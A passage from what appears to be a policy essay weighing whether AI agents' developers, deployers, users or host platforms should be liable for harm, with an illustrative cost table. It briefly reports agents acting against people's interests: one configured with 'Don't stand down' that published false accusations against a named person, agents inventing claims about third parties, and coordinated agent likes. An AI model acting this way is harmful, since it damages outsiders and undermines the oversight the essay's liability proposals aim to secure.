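3. The developer decides which steps the agent can take without asking, and could make it ask before any step that is irreversible, expensive or affects other people.
4. If the developer leaves out that check and the agent publishes a harmful claim that nobody reviewed, the main responsibility is the developer's.

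The description of who decides what fits Heyneman and the bookshop owner, but it fits MJ Rathbun's deployer less well, because the agent's personality file included "Don't stand down". Anyone who writes or keeps such a line has chosen some of how the agent behaves, as well as its goal. Yao accepts that the deployer's share of responsibility depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

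The comparison with contractors is weaker. Victims can usually sue the contractor, which makes it more acceptable not to hold the customer liable. Nobody can sue an agent, so Yao treats the developer like a company that gave the contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. Treating developers this way is a reasonable policy, but existing contractor law doesn't require it.

Yao's strongest argument is that agents should need approval before they make a large payment or publish factual claims about somebody. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. Yao concedes that users may get into the habit of approving everything, which seems likely for a shop owner who bought the agent because she had no time to post.

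Yao would place more of the responsibility on users who knowingly switch the checks off, but would not treat permission to "send replies autonomously" as covering invented accusations against a third party. Yao would also require developers or deployers to keep secure logs, and would let courts hold gaps in the logs against whoever controlled them. In the matplotlib case, that would count against the deployer, who deleted the machines.

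A US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. Its sponsors argue in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* that this would give companies a reason to put safety before speed. According to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a deployer who substantially modifies a system would count as its developer. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could help the bookshop owner if the service's terms made her liable for everything.

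These arguments are much stronger for the company that builds the agent software than for the laboratory that trains the model. A laboratory can train its model to ask before acting, but it can't add an approval step to somebody else's program.

#### Would liability end open-source agents?

The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* predicts that open-source communities "will retreat" if lawmakers expose developers and deployers to open-ended lawsuits. The R Street Institute's *R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield* promotes a liability shield for open-source AI. Both concern AI in general, but the worry applies to agents too. Volunteers who give away an agent program earn nothing from it to pay for damages or insurance, so they may stop publishing.

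Choi (2026) replies in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that a special exemption for open-source AI would repeat the discredited rule that charities could not be sued. Generosity doesn't excuse a lack of due care. For a volunteer, due care might take little work, such as adding a default setting that makes the agent ask before it publishes anything about a named person.

Another way to protect volunteers is to hold whoever deploys a model liable, as the online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes. A company then couldn't escape liability by choosing an open-source model. The worry about open source is therefore a good argument against strict liability for volunteers, but a weak one against requiring sensible defaults or holding deployers liable.

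### The deployer

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them:

1. A company is responsible for what its human writers publish for it and for contracts that its human agents sign in its name.
2. An AI agent that does the same work acts for the company in the same way.
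3. If companies could blame the AI, they would have a strong incentive to replace people with it.
4. The law should therefore treat what the agent says as the company's own words.

Comparing an agent to human staff is easy to accept when the deployer is a business, but the rule that makes employers liable for their staff doesn't cover software. Courts or lawmakers would have to attribute the agent's words directly to the deployer, as a Canadian tribunal effectively did with Air Canada's chatbot.

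The incentive problem is the strongest part of the argument. An employer would have reason to choose an AI that costs less than a writer and also removes the employer's liability, even if the AI made more mistakes. This reasoning is weaker for hobbyists, who would not have hired a writer anyway.

Schneier and Sanders begin with the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews. UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes it as a preliminary ruling that temporarily bars Google from spreading false claims about two publishers. The ruling does little to settle whether duties should fall on the developer or the deployer, because Google is both.

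Schneier and Sanders accept that their rule might make AI lawyers, doctors and media influencers unprofitable, and write "We're OK with this outcome," because they think nobody has to accommodate untrustworthy systems. But they don't limit the rule to careless companies, so a careful deployer could have to give up an agent that is useful on the whole. Herbosch avoids this by judging deployers on what they could have known. The two sides disagree about who should pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. For harm to outsiders, Schneier and Sanders have the better answer when the deployer is a company that can insure itself, because otherwise the company saves money at the victim's expense.

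### The user

Host platforms like to place the responsibility on users. Since 9 October 2026, users of X have been responsible for features that "perform autonomous actions" on their behalf, according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026). The best case for this position is:

1. The user asked for the agent and benefits from what it does.
2. The user gives it instructions and can switch it off.
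3. People who benefit from a risky activity and can stop it should pay for the harm it causes.

Users benefit from the agent, but so do the company that charges for it and the network that sells advertising around its posts. Switching the agent off helps only after someone has noticed a problem. The bookshop owner learned about the false allegation from the rival, after customers had seen it.

The principle that people should be liable for risks they benefit from has an old precedent in farming. According to the essay on no-fault liability, owners are commonly liable for damage by their animals, whatever they intended. The comparison works fairly well for a hobbyist who runs an agent at home. The bookshop owner is more like someone who pays to keep a horse at a stable, since the service holds the agent's credentials and controls its schedule.

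Foreseeability is also a problem for claims based on carelessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and that the user can foresee only some of them, such as the steps a task obviously requires. It predicts that users' liability will grow as the risks become better known. The attack on Shambaugh has already publicised one of those risks.

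Companies also place different amounts of responsibility on users in different countries. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the terms of service for Meta's agent and found that the British terms protect consumers far more than the American ones. Meta is responsible for more of the agent's mistakes in Britain, so terms of service are weak evidence about who ought to be responsible.

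People who are reluctant to leave blame with a machine may still blame users. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, participants divided the fault among a victim, a deployer, a user and an AI system, and then divided it again without the AI. In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, three participants initially gave the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the deployer had absorbed the AI's whole share, its own share would have risen to 55 percent and the others would not have changed. Any part of the 15 percent that goes to the user increases what the user owes, and any part that goes to the victim reduces what the victim receives.

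Many individual users also couldn't pay a large claim. Yao suggests compulsory insurance or compensation funds for such cases and notes that insurers have begun to sell cover for AI liability. Insurance would suit the bookshop better than it would suit a teenager running an agent for fun.

### The host platform

*Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, offers an argument that hosts should share responsibility even when they have no agents of their own. *Operational Agency* (2026) is mainly about how to trace an AI's behaviour back to the people who designed it, but its case about platforms can be put as follows:

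1. A platform that lets agents interact without moderation has made a decision about safety, just as a developer does by leaving out a filter.
2. Agents can pick up harmful strategies from thousands of other agents, so that nobody can trace the result to one owner.
3. Platform immunity exists largely to protect human expression, and that reason is weaker when the speakers are software.
4. Courts should therefore ask whether the platform took reasonable care.

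Moltbook clearly chose to admit agents, since it invited them and wrote the instructions they follow. An ordinary social network has less choice about agents that pose as people. It can decide how hard to look for them, but it can't moderate them separately if it doesn't know which accounts are agents.

Harm that nobody can trace to one owner may be rarer than the article suggests. Most of the viral Moltbook themes that Li traced showed signs of human involvement. The mutual likes in week three come from 20 accounts, all run by the same service. When harm does come from many unconnected agents, the host may be the only party that could have stopped it.

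The free speech claim is the weakest, since people publish through agents. Even if agents' posts deserved less protection, a network that feared lawsuits over them would probably also remove human posts that looked automated. A duty to reduce risk across the whole service avoids much of this problem, because the network doesn't have to defend every post in court.

#### Would hosts ban all automation?

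Making hosts liable for agents' posts would give them another reason to ban agents, since a ban is the simplest way to avoid liability. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines what happens when platforms can refuse automation for any reason, including to protect their business models.

One economic model has a user, an agent company and a platform, which all invest before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform can block agents at will, users and agent companies invest too little, because the platform could make their work worthless. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, the agent companies invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm.

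Zhang and Xu favour a middle course, in which a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it met certain standards. These include clear authorisation, limits on activity and records that others can audit. The platform could still block agents that didn't meet them. The simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't predict the size of the gains.

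The model also supports platform control where risks to other people outweigh the benefits of automation. That may be the case more often for public posting than for private tasks such as sorting messages. If lawmakers forced networks to admit certified agents, it would be unfair to make the networks pay for those agents' posts as if they had chosen to admit the agents. Lawmakers could still require the networks to respond to complaints.

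### Cheapest prevention in numbers

Invented figures make it easier to see how the principle of cheapest prevention works. Suppose there are 1,000 agent accounts. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of publishing a post that does $20,000 of harm, so the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year. Each party can take one precaution:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm averted | Net gain |
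|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer sets safer defaults | $30,000 | 50%, or $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Deployer reviews posts | $100,000 | 70%, or $140,000 | $40,000 |
| User supervises the agent | $300,000 | 80%, or $160,000 | −$140,000 |
| Host platform detects harmful posts | $60,000 | 40%, or $80,000 | $20,000 |

Supervision by users prevents the most harm but costs more than it saves. The developer's default settings prevent much less harm but produce the largest net gain, so the duty should fall on the developer.

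Adding another precaution to the defaults would cost more than it saved. The defaults leave $100,000 of expected harm. If review by deployers averted 70 percent of that, it would save $70,000 at a cost of $100,000. Detection by the host would save $40,000 at a cost of $60,000. But if each harmful post did $30,000 of damage, the defaults would leave $150,000 of expected harm, and review would save $105,000, making it just worth adding to the defaults.

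#### Modified software

If half the accounts run modified software that drops the defaults, the developer still spends $30,000 but averts only $50,000 of harm, so the net gain falls to $20,000. Review by deployers still has a net gain of $40,000, which is now the largest. It has the largest net gain whenever more than 30 percent of the accounts run modified software.

Another option is to keep the defaults for the unmodified half and require review only for the modified half. If review costs $100 per account, this also gains $40,000, because each half contributes $20,000. An advantage is that the people who removed the protection pay for the review. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly argues that stripping out safeguards should reduce the developer's share of liability and increase the deployer's or user's. However, the review requirement is hard to enforce, because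 someone who removes a safeguard to attack people won't review the agent's posts afterwards.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation identifies who should act but does not settle who should pay. A commercial developer could recover its $30,000 by charging customers $30 per account, while a volunteer who gives the software away has no customers to charge.

It also counts only harm that can be measured in money. Shambaugh reported no financial loss, so the attack on him would barely count. The misleading likes in week three harm many readers slightly, and none of them would sue. A false post that changed an election would be extremely harmful and hard to value, and an average of $20,000 does not reflect such rare disasters.

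The defaults may also hold back truthful complaints about businesses along with false ones, a loss to readers that the $30,000 doesn't include. The number of accounts is fixed at 1,000, although liability could change it. An owner who had to pay for the expected harm of $200 a year might decide that the agent wasn't worth keeping. Herbosch notes that a rule based on carelessness may fail to discourage excessive activity in this way, because people who take enough care don't pay for the harm that remains.

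Above all, nobody knows the real figures, and they would change as people modified the software. If the developer alone were liable, deployers would have no financial reason to notice when the defaults stopped working. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from American toxic-waste cleanup law, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This would give every party a reason to keep records, but a small shop would have to spend more than a laboratory to prove it was not liable.
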